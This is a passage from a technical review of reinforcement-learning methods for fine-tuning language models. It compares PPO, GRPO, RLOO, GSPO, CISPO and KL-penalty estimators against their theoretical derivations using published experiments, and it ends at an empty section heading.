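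Zhang and Ranganath tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two dialogue datasets, treating a trained judge's preferences as the true ones. Supervised training and DPO with a strong penalty did about as well as the theory predicted, but RLHF fell well short. They then tried 72 versions of win-rate optimisation, varying the function of preference probability, the penalty and the source of the preference estimates. In 19 of them, the trained model lost to the model it started from more often than it won.

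Replacing the learned reward model with the true judge lowered the win rate in all eight matched comparisons, in one case from 70.5% to 42.0%, although it should have helped. A likely reason is noise, since the version with the true judge scored each response against a single random opponent, while ordinary RLHF used the reward directly. Across all the versions, the final training loss correlated strongly with the win rate, while the function of preference probability, the penalty strength and the source of the estimates had no significant effect. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that supervised training is the easiest method to optimise and RLHF the hardest, the reverse of the methods' ranking in theory.

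This may overstate the difficulty, since all 72 versions used one standard implementation of PPO, and Xu and colleagues had found that PPO's performance depends heavily on implementation details. Even so, a derivation that identifies the right target doesn't ensure that the available algorithms can reach it.

### Which predictions came first

DPO's derivation in 2023 implied that offline and online training would do equally well. This was the clearest advance prediction in this area, and it was wrong under realistic conditions. Zhang and Ranganath's ranking also came before their own experiments, but optimisation difficulties kept RLHF from achieving the advantage the ranking implied.

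Coverage theory mostly explained results that people already had. Its central ideas are much older than DPO (Song and colleagues cite work on global coverage from 2008), so somebody could have predicted the gap between online and offline training in 2023. But Song and colleagues published their proof in June 2024 and offer it as an explanation of such findings, which Xu and colleagues and Tang and colleagues had already reported. HyPO and χPO are better evidence for the theory, because in each case it suggested a specific change, and the change had the expected effect on how far the policy drifted from the reference model.

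Swamy and colleagues formed their hypothesis after seeing the gap and rejecting other explanations, but they then used it to predict where the gap would vanish. These predictions are the most informative of the group, even though the same team made and tested them. The team also expects a larger gap on tasks that need long-range planning. Coverage theory would predict the same, because longer tasks have more possible responses, so a large gap there would not distinguish the two accounts. A better test would keep the length and the dataset fixed and vary only how hard the answers are to check, while confirming that the reward model stays accurate enough to be useful.

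## Normalisation, clipping and importance ratios in reinforcement learning

The theorems that compare offline and online training assume that the optimiser finds the best policy. In practice, algorithms have to search for it using a limited number of sampled responses, and the popular ones all change the policy gradient to make the search more stable or reduce the computation it needs. Researchers can calculate how each change biases the update, and can test the components separately to see whether the bias matters.

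### From TRPO's guarantee to PPO's clip

Generating responses is slow, so developers usually take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the responses come from an old policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, that differs from the current one. Algorithms correct for this with an importance ratio, which for token $t$ of a response is

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

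If the current policy is 1.5 times as likely to write a token as the old policy was, the token's advantage $A_t$ is multiplied by $\rho_t = 1.5$. The average of $\rho_t A_t$ is the surrogate objective. It only approximates the true improvement, because each ratio corrects for the changed probability of one token but not of the tokens before it.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced the algorithm TRPO, limits this error. In the form given by *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019), the result is

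$$\eta(\pi) \;\ge\; L(\pi) - C\,\max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big), \qquad C=\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\max|A|$$

Here $\eta$ is the policy's true performance, $L$ is the surrogate's estimate of it, and $s$ is a state, which for a language model means the prompt and the text so far. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The two sides are equal at the old policy, so any policy that raises the right-hand side performs at least as well as the old one, and repeating this step never makes the policy worse.

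The guarantee is too conservative to use directly. With $\gamma=0.99$, $C$ is 39,600 times the largest advantage, so the penalty permits only tiny steps. To allow larger updates, TRPO replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence as an approximation. The limit applies to the average divergence, whereas the theorem uses the largest. According to *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), using the average was a heuristic until that paper provided a bound to justify it. Language model developers usually set $\gamma$ to 1, which makes $C$ infinite, so the original bound no longer provides a guarantee.

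PPO moves further from the theorem. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) drops the KL limit and clips the ratio instead:

$$J_{\mathrm{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

If $\epsilon=0.2$ and a token has a positive advantage, raising its probability increases the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that the objective is flat, so the token contributes no gradient. For a negative advantage, the gradient stops once the ratio falls below 0.8. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as a way to approximate a trust region without TRPO's computationally demanding second-order calculations.

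The clipped objective is a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, which is a much weaker property than TRPO's lower bound on true performance. Ratios can also leave the clipping range, because clipping only stops a token's own term in the objective from pushing its ratio further out. Updates for other tokens can still do so through shared parameters.

### Plain REINFORCE

PPO's precautions against destructive updates come from robotics and games, where training often starts from a random policy and one bad update can ruin the policy. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that when fine-tuning a language model, gradients are less noisy and destructive updates are rare, because the model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step.

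They tested this by varying or removing parts of PPO. PPO's advantage estimates depend on a parameter $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ the estimate uses the reward the response actually received, which is noisy but unbiased. Lower values rely more on a second network's predictions, which reduces noise but adds bias. In runs with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ fell, so the unbiased estimate was best. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it, if anything, slightly improved results.

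Removing the clip, the ratio and the bias leaves little more than the policy gradient. REINFORCE simplifies this further by treating the whole response as a single action. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples $k$ responses to each prompt and subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other $k-1$. A response's own reward doesn't enter its baseline, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased. The table shows the percentage of comparisons against reference responses that each method won, as judged by GPT-4.

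| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with a running average as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO without clipping, $\lambda=1$ | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The methods closest to the theorem beat PPO in every column, but PPO's 32.0% is suspiciously low. Its dialogue responses with Llama averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO, so this run may have gone wrong. Xu and colleagues got PPO to beat DPO after working carefully on its implementation. RLOO also had the advantage of several samples per prompt. With only one sample, REINFORCE lost to DPO on both dialogue tests.

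The component tests are more convincing than the ranking. TRPO's theorem is correct, but the problem it guards against hardly arose in these runs, because the policy changed slowly between batches. When the current policy equals the old one, every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. Clipping matters more in newer systems that train on responses several updates old.

### The two divisions in GRPO

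GRPO keeps PPO's clip. For a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, it maximises

$$J_{\mathrm{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\big)\Big], \qquad \hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

usually with a KL penalty as well. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that both divisions, by the standard deviation and by the response length $|y_i|$, bias the gradient.

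Their argument is short. Written out token by token, the policy gradient for one response is

$$(r_i-b)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

The baseline $b$ can be any number that doesn't depend on the response. Subtracting the group's mean reward is almost exactly right. The mean includes the response's own reward, but this only multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$, which a slightly higher learning rate cancels. The derived gradient contains neither of GRPO's two divisions. Liu, Chen and colleagues call the version without them Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right".

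An example of the first division uses eight answers to a mathematics problem, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one.

| Right answers | Right, with division | Wrong, with division | Right, without | Wrong, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |

With seven of the eight answers right, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing triples the advantages. With four right, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing only doubles them. The division therefore raises the weight of very easy questions, and by symmetry very hard ones, by about 50% relative to questions of medium difficulty. They still have less weight than medium questions. The absolute values of the easy question's eight advantages add up to 44% of the medium question's total without the division and 66% with it.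 If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Whether dividing by the standard deviation counts as a bias depends on the objective. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. The gradient of expected reward is $\nabla p$. In a large group the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. The division therefore gives a biased gradient for the success rate but an unbiased one for this other function, in which going from 90% to 100% counts about three times as much as going from 50% to 60%. A developer might reasonably want that weighting, and the algebra doesn't establish which objective is better.

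Dividing by length is harder to defend. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, GRPO pushes down each token of the short answer with a weight of 0.01 and each token of the long one with a weight of 0.001. A model can therefore reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by making the answer longer. Among right answers, the short ones get more encouragement per token.

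This predicts that GRPO should produce wrong answers that keep getting longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew under both while the reward was rising. Once the reward levelled off, they kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO, whose wrong answers on five benchmarks were much shorter. Accuracy was about the same. The loss probably caused part of the growth in response length that many researchers had taken as a sign that models were learning to reason at length. The experiment removed both divisions at once, but only the length division has an obvious connection to the result.

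Some implementations of PPO have the same problem as GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined five open-source implementations and found that all five divide by response length, though the original objective doesn't. They suspect that programmers copied the division from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every text has the same length. Published results for "PPO" may therefore come from a different algorithm from the one in its derivation.

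### Component tests of normalisation and averaging

Several later algorithms change these parts of GRPO. The best known, DAPO, averages over all the tokens in a group instead of over each response, raises the upper clipping limit, skips questions whose answers are all right or all wrong, and penalises overlong responses. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such changes separately on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used easy, medium and hard mathematics problems to train both base models, which have had only pretraining, and aligned models, which have also had fine-tuning.

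On easy problems, the models soon got nearly everything right, so the standard deviation of their rewards shrank, and dividing by it inflated the gradients and destabilised training. Removing the division helped in this case, but it made little difference on hard problems, where rewards stayed varied. The most reliable choice was to subtract the group's mean reward and divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

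Averaging the loss with equal weight on every token worked better for base models, particularly on difficult data. For aligned models, averaging over each response, as GRPO does, usually led to faster learning and better final results.

Liu, Liu and colleagues then combined the two changes that had helped base models, the batch-wide standard deviation and the equal weighting of tokens, with an otherwise ordinary PPO loss, and called the result Lite PPO. It beat GRPO and DAPO on base models, and on the small ones it kept improving after the other two had peaked and collapsed.

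Lite PPO was developed by trial and error, but it closely resembles the method one would derive from the algebra. A batch-wide standard deviation rescales every question by the same amount, so it doesn't change their relative weights, and weighting tokens equally removes the incentive to write long wrong answers. The results for aligned models don't fit the algebra, since the length bias is present whichever model training starts from. The evidence for both patterns is limited, because the published configuration lists only one random seed and the shaded bands around the learning curves show fluctuation within each run rather than variation between repeated runs.

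*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study of an 8-billion-parameter model, compared GRPO's division by the standard deviation within each group, division by the standard deviation across the batch, and no division. All three performed similarly. If accuracy on mathematics were the only concern, the bias from dividing by the standard deviation would seem to matter little.

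It matters a great deal for some other purposes, such as predicting the probability of uncertain events. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained models to do this. The model outputs a probability $\hat p$, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. This reward is highest on average when the model outputs the true probability, so a model that maximises it should be well calibrated, meaning that events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

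The main test used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and data from experiments that switch off genes in cells. The model had to predict whether a given gene would have a strong effect.

| Algorithm | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 67% |

GRPO made the model very overconfident, and removing the division fixed this. Accuracy hardly changed, because it depends only on whether $\hat p$ is above or below 50%. In a simulation where the true probabilities were known, GRPO pushed every prediction to the highest or lowest value available. Clipping did not cause this bias, even with a threshold of 0.001.

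Suppose an event has a true probability of 80%, and half of the model's answers are 70% and half are 90%. If the event happens, the 90% answer gets a reward 0.13 above the group's mean. If it doesn't, the 90% answer gets 0.55 below the mean. The average advantage of the 90% answer is $0.8\times0.13-0.2\times0.55\approx-0.01$, so training should be almost neutral between the two answers. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of both differences to 1, which removes the information that being confidently wrong loses more reward than being confidently right gains. The average advantage becomes $0.8-0.2=+0.6$, and training pushes hard towards 90%.

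Liu, Chen and colleagues had already identified the standard deviation as a source of bias, but expected it to distort the balance between easy and hard questions. The algebra was enough to identify the risk, but not to predict where the damage would appear. A developer who checked only accuracy on mathematics would have missed the damage. Bereket and Leskovec mention predicting human preferences as another task with uncertain outcomes, so the finding is relevant to alignment as well as to science.

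### Sequence ratios and capped weights

Researchers at Alibaba introduced Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) in 2025, arguing that the importance ratio should apply to the whole response because the reward does. GRPO instead corrects each token separately using a single sample, which adds noise that builds up over long responses.

The ratio for a whole response is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$, the product of its token ratios. It has strong theoretical support because the average of this ratio times the advantage, over the old policy's responses, equals the new policy's true improvement, which leaves no approximation error for TRPO's penalty to cover. However, the ratio is noisy. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000, and a single response can dominate the batch.

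GSPO therefore takes a root:

$$s(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

In the example, $s$ is 1.01. GSPO makes one clipping decision for the whole response, with a far narrower range than PPO's. Limiting $s$ to 1.004 still lets a 1,000-token response become about 54 times as likely. The argument for judging whole responses is principled, but taking the root is a heuristic, because $s$ no longer converts an average under the old policy into an average under the new policy.

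*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates TRPO's bound for whole responses, with a penalty on the largest KL divergence for any prompt. It then limits the average divergence instead, the same shortcut TRPO took in 2015. For whole responses the surrogate is already exact on average, so the better reason to limit how far the policy moves is that a finite batch estimates the surrogate badly when importance ratios become extreme.

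CISPO, introduced by the Chinese company MiniMax, keeps token ratios and changes what happens to large ones. Its gradient is

$$\min(\rho_{i,t},\,c)\;\hat A_i\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

where $c$ is a cap. Take a token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.5. PPO's clip gives it no weight, while CISPO gives it a weight of 1.5. At a ratio of 10 and a cap of 5, CISPO's weight is 5. Statisticians know this technique as truncated importance sampling. It accepts some bias to limit noise but never discards a token entirely.

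### The comparison at scale

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare such choices. They trained on mathematics problems, measured the pass rate on held-out problems, and fitted a curve to each run:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$C$ is the computing time used so far, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling that the run approaches. $B$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ describe how quickly the pass rate rises. Having separate parameters for speed and ceiling makes it possible to distinguish methods that learn quickly from methods that reach a higher final pass rate. The margin of error on the ceiling, estimated from three repeated runs, is about 0.02.

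The ScaleRL study started from a setup much like GRPO with DAPO's clipping and changed one component at a time. Both GSPO and CISPO reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO's loss. The study then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed them one by one, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. In this recipe, DAPO's loss reached about the same ceiling as CISPO, but more slowly, with $B$ at 1.77 compared with 2.01 for CISPO. CISPO's higher ceiling in the first setup had depended on weaknesses elsewhere in that setup, so an accurate test of the loss in one recipe gave a poor estimate of its effect in another.

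The losses also differed in how much tuning they needed. DAPO's ceiling rose with the upper clipping limit up to a point and then fell, so a poor value lowers the performance a model can reach, however long it trains. Liu, Liu and colleagues also found that the best limit varied between models. Raising it helped aligned models but did nothing for base models or made them worse. Among the aligned models, the 4B did best at 1.32 and the 8B at 1.28. CISPO, by contrast, performed the same with caps of 4, 5 and 8.

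The clipping range recommended by GSPO's inventors, on the order of 0.0001, worked poorly for Khatri and colleagues. At around ten times that width, the exact value hardly mattered. But several GSPO runs diverged partway through training, with sudden drops in performance. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8B model but not for Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only part of the network. Khatri and colleagues looked for a bug and found none.

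GSPO's inventors recommended it partly because it stabilised mixture-of-experts models, and researchers at Alibaba have since used it to train one with 30 billion parameters successfully. A developer can't tell from the theoretical case for whole-response ratios which of these results to expect. Khatri and colleagues chose CISPO because it was stable and easy to tune.

### Clipping decisions and mismatched software

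Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), the team behind that 30B model, also examined why the clip makes training fragile. In *Clipping Bottleneck*, they point out that the ratio in PPO's loss determines both whether a token contributes and how much it contributes. They multiplied the ratio by random noise between 0.8 and 1.2, with three runs per setting. Training became unstable and the model's responses lost their variety when the noise affected both. When it affected only the size of the contribution, training was stable and the peak score on a mathematics competition rose from about 37% to 40%.

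Errors in the size of updates therefore did little harm. This is consistent with another of their tests, in which replacing DAPO's normalised advantages with raw rewards of +1 and −1 gave a similar peak score, about 38%, but took twice as many steps to reach it. Theory predicts this for the baseline, which should affect only the noise in the updates.

Further tests showed that the gain came from tokens just outside the clipping range, which the noise sometimes brought back inside. Yang and colleagues based a method on this finding. It multiplies an excluded token's ratio by a random number between 0.9 and 1.1 and keeps the token if the result falls inside the range. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method scored 40.8% on average over three runs, compared with 35.8% for DAPO, a difference of more than four standard errors. It also improved GSPO on the 30B model.

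They derived a formula for the method's average effect afterwards. If $u$ is the upper limit and the random number lies within $\delta$ of 1, a token with ratio $r$ just above $u$ keeps a fraction

$$\frac{1}{4\delta}\left(\frac{u^2}{r^2}-(1-\delta)^2\right)$$

of its gradient. With $u=1.28$ and $\delta=0.1$, this starts at a little under half and reaches zero at a ratio of 1.42. Yang and colleagues conclude that randomness itself helps, because three fixed schedules for reducing the gradient scored only 37.7% to 39.0%. But those schedules start at full weight and never reach zero, so they differ from the random method in shape as well as in randomness. The gap to the best of them is also less than two standard errors. A fixed schedule that used the derived formula would have been a fairer test.

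Accidental errors in the ratio are common. Large systems generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The two programs do the same calculation slightly differently, so they can assign different probabilities to a token even when the parameters are identical. If the generator gives a rare token a probability of 0.0100 and the trainer gives it 0.0125, the ratio is 1.25 before any learning, and a clip at 1.2 discards the token if its advantage is positive.

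Khatri and colleagues reduced the mismatch by using 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer in both programs. In their early setup, with DAPO's loss, this raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. No derivation of a loss includes numerical precision, but every derivation that uses importance ratios assumes the denominator is the probability with which the system actually sampled the token.

In the full ScaleRL recipe, the same fix made little difference to the 8B model. This may be because small errors do the most harm when they flip a decision to keep or discard a token, as the experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest, and CISPO doesn't make such decisions. But the fix improved Scout, which also used CISPO, so mismatch must be able to do harm in other ways too.

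## Tests of the mathematically correct KL penalty

The divisions in GRPO bias the part of the update that comes from the reward. The part that comes from the KL penalty can also be biased, for a less obvious reason. Lambert notes that most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026, so an error in it affects many training runs. The penalty is also a good test of derivations, because a few lines of algebra give different predictions for four ways of coding it.

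### Three estimates of one divergence

The KL divergence is an average over everything the policy might write, so in practice a program estimates it from sampled tokens. Let $u=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ be the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a sampled token. John Schulman, the lead author of the TRPO and PPO papers, described three estimates in a blog post:

$$K1=-\log u,\qquad K2=\tfrac12(\log u)^2,\qquad K3=u-1-\log u$$

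K1 is the definition of the divergence applied to one sample. Its average is right, but single values are noisy and sometimes negative, which the true divergence never is. K3 adds $u-1$ to K1, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so its average is also right. K3 is never negative and usually varies less than K1, and *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives these as the reasons GRPO uses it. K2's average is not exactly right, but the error is small when the two models are similar.

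### From an estimate to a gradient

Training needs the gradient of the divergence, and an unbiased estimate of a quantity doesn't automatically supply an unbiased gradient. Changing the parameters changes the value of the estimate for each token, and it also changes how often each token comes up. If $K$ is any of the three estimates,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[K]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta K]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[K\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$$

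Adding $K$ to the loss gives only the first term, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed. Subtracting $K$ from the reward gives only the second, because the policy gradient treats rewards as constants. InstructGPT's penalty was in the reward, and GRPO moved it to the loss. For K1 and K3, the two terms add up to the correct gradient, but either term alone may be wrong.

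Suppose the reference model gives tokens A and B a probability of 50% each, and the policy has moved to 80% and 20%. The true divergence is 0.19. The last two columns of the table give the gradient with respect to the log odds of A. The correct gradient is 0.22. A positive gradient means training moves the probability of A back towards 50%.

| Estimate | Value for A | Value for B | Average | Gradient, in the loss | Gradient, in the reward |
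|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.22 |
| K2 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| K3 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.30 | −0.08 |

K1 gives the correct gradient when it is added to the reward, but its gradient averages to zero when it is added to the loss. Adding K3 to the loss gives the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. That divergence is also smallest when the two models agree, so it still works as a penalty.

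In this example, putting K3 in the reward pushes the model in the wrong direction. B has become too rare, but K3 penalizes B more than A, so training makes B even rarer. If A reaches 99%, this push is about ten times as strong as the correct push toward B would be. The direction isn't always wrong, since it depends on the two models' probabilities.

Tang and Munos set out most of this analysis in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (June 2025). They call the effect of K3 in the loss "incidental", and show why with a more general estimator, $-\log u+\lambda(u-1)$. Its average equals the KL divergence for every $\lambda$, but in the loss its gradient is $\lambda$ times that of the opposite divergence. The whole penalty therefore comes from the $\lambda(u-1)$ term, whose purpose was to reduce noise.

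Tang and Munos also point out that K2 gives the correct gradient for a single token when placed in the loss, even though its average does not equal the KL divergence. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same result, and *Towards Transparent RAG* (2025) replaced GRPO's K3 with K2 for this reason.

### Four predictions and four results

In *A Comedy of Estimators* (December 2025), Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested K1 and K3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, using RLOO and penalty strengths $\beta$ of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

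| Estimate and position | Prediction from the algebra | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | the intended penalty | stable |
| K1 in the loss | no penalty, plus some noise | sometimes like no penalty, sometimes unstable |
| K3 in the reward | a biased penalty | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | a penalty on the opposite divergence | stable, but less accurate than K1 in the reward |

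The prediction for K1 in the loss was only partly right. Some Qwen runs behaved as if there were no penalty, but the Llama runs were unstable at every $\beta$ except 0.1. Shah and colleagues suggest that noise caused the instability. The extra term averages to zero, but it adds random noise to each batch, and this noise grows with $\beta$. The algebra describes the average update, which can be correct even when a run is unstable.

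Knowing that a gradient is biased wasn't enough to predict the outcome either. K3's gradient is biased in both positions, yet training collapsed with K3 in the reward and was stable with it in the loss. The direction of the bias is more informative. In the loss, K3 always pulls the policy towards the reference model, while in the reward it can push the policy away.

Shah and colleagues also put each estimate in both the loss and the reward. This restores both terms of the gradient, so it should fix K3 even though K3 in the reward had caused collapse. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B for 150 steps at $\beta=0.1$, K3 in both positions did about as well in training as K1 in the reward, and it had the best results of any version on subjects outside the training data. This is the study's strongest evidence for the theory, because few people would have guessed without the algebra that adding a harmful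 term to a mediocre one would improve it.

At $\beta=0.05$, Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss. The relative gain was 6.21% on two sets of mathematics problems and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology. A rise from 50% to 53%, for example, is a relative gain of 6%. Llama showed the reverse pattern, gaining 15.94% on mathematics and only 3.65% on the sciences. Neither pattern follows from the algebra. Shah and colleagues measured how far the policies had moved and how varied their outputs were, but concluded that these measurements don't explain the gap.

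### Whether the penalty helps at all

Accuracy fell as the penalty strength $\beta$ rose, and the smallest value tested did best. Following the correct gradient maximises reward minus the KL penalty, so it applies the penalty in full whether or not the penalty is useful. If the best strength is zero, estimating the penalty more accurately has little value.

The study only partly compares training with and without a penalty. The training curves for K1 in the loss include runs with $\beta=0$, but the main accuracy tests compare the two stable versions only with each other and with the untrained model. In a further experiment that trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, the run with no penalty did best. The study therefore shows that K1 in the reward beats K3 in the loss when a policy trains on its own fresh responses, but it doesn't show that either is better than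 using no penalty.

Even that comparison may partly reflect a difference in penalty strength, because the same $\beta$ doesn't have the same effect in both. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, the reference model gives each a 50% probability, and the right one earns a reward of 1. At $\beta=0.05$, the best policy under the intended objective almost never gives the wrong answer, while the best policy under the objective that K3 in the loss optimises gives it 2.4% of the time. K3 in the loss is therefore the stronger penalty in this example, and weaker penalties did better in these experiments. For long responses the difference could go the other way, because K1 in the reward also penalises each token for the divergence of the tokens after it.

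Tang and Munos had avoided this problem by comparing policies that had moved equally far from the reference model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same mathematics problems and plotted reward against divergence. K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar curves, while K1 in the loss got the least reward for a given divergence. Some of the advantage that Shah and colleagues found could therefore come from comparing two points on the same curve. But Tang and Munos plotted reward during training, not accuracy on new problems, so their result doesn't rule out a real difference.

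A method can also produce better responses without scoring higher on the objective. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) derives an algorithm that builds the KL penalty into its estimates of each token's value, whereas PPO handles the penalty in an ad hoc way. The algorithm only matched PPO on reward minus penalty, but a language model judge consistently preferred its responses to PPO's.

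The penalty helped more clearly when the training responses were several updates old, as they often are in large systems. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a number puzzle with delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates and $\beta=0.005$. Training was unstable with no penalty and stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. It was unstable again with K1 in the loss or K3 in the reward. With Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, K1 in the reward again gave better final results than K3 in the loss. The proof doesn't explain this, since all four versions give biased gradients when the responses come from an older policy.

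### Policies far from the reference model

Tang and Munos suggest that the choice of estimate made little difference in their mathematics runs because the policy stayed close to the reference model, where the two directions of the divergence are nearly equal. To test a case where the models start far apart, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence between them. Training with the correct gradient for each token steadily reduced the divergence, while training with K3 in the loss made little progress.

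One improvement on the token-by-token gradient accounts for the effect of each token on later ones. An early word changes the rest of the response, and so changes the divergence at later tokens. K2 and K3 in the loss ignore this effect, but K1 in the reward includes it. So when Shah and colleagues compared K1 in the reward with K3 in the loss, they changed both the direction of the divergence and whether the gradient included the effect of early tokens on later ones. Testing K2 in the loss would have separated these two changes, but their study left out K2.

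Evidence on K2 comes from a diffusion language model, which starts with a masked response and fills in the tokens in stages instead of writing from left to right. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) treated the whole response as one action and put the penalty in the loss. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind to solve small Sudoku puzzles. K2 trained stably and reached the highest reward. K1 made some progress and then collapsed, while K3 stayed at a low reward.

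K1's collapse fits the prediction that it applies no penalty in this position. K3 probably failed more because of noise than bias. For a whole response, $u$ can take the same extreme values as the importance ratios that GSPO has to shrink by taking a root. K2 contains only the logarithm of $u$, so it avoids these extremes. Ou and colleagues also replaced K3 with K2 in an earlier algorithm that works token by token, but correcting the gradient did very little there. At the three response lengths they tested, accuracy went from 26.7% to 26.3%, from 24.1% to 23.1%, and from 15.9% to 18.8%.

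### DeepSeek's correction

The Chinese company DeepSeek, which introduced GRPO, changed its KL term in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It kept K3 in the loss but multiplied it by the importance ratio $\rho$:

$$\rho\,(u-1-\log u)$$

The stated purpose is to correct for responses that come from an older policy. But the change also fixes the gradient when the two policies are identical and $\rho=1$. The ratio depends on the parameters, so differentiating it supplies the missing second term:

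$$\nabla_\theta(\rho K3)=\rho\,\big[(1-u)+(u-1-\log u)\big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=-\rho\log u\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

The two copies of $u-1$ cancel, and at $\rho=1$ the result equals K2's gradient for each sample. Shah and colleagues mention that other researchers had derived this correction earlier in 2025.

The cancellation matters most for tokens that the policy has made very unlikely. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 10% and the policy gives it 0.01%, then $u=1{,}000$. Ordinary K3 in the loss raises that token's probability with a weight of 999, while the corrected version uses a weight of 6.9. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes noisy updates and unstable training to these large weights.

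DeepSeek's adoption of the correction is some evidence that it helps at scale, but the report presents it alongside several other stabilising changes and gives no separate test of it. The report also states that a weak penalty or none can be better for mathematics, which agrees with Shah and colleagues' findings.

### The correct penalty inside GRPO

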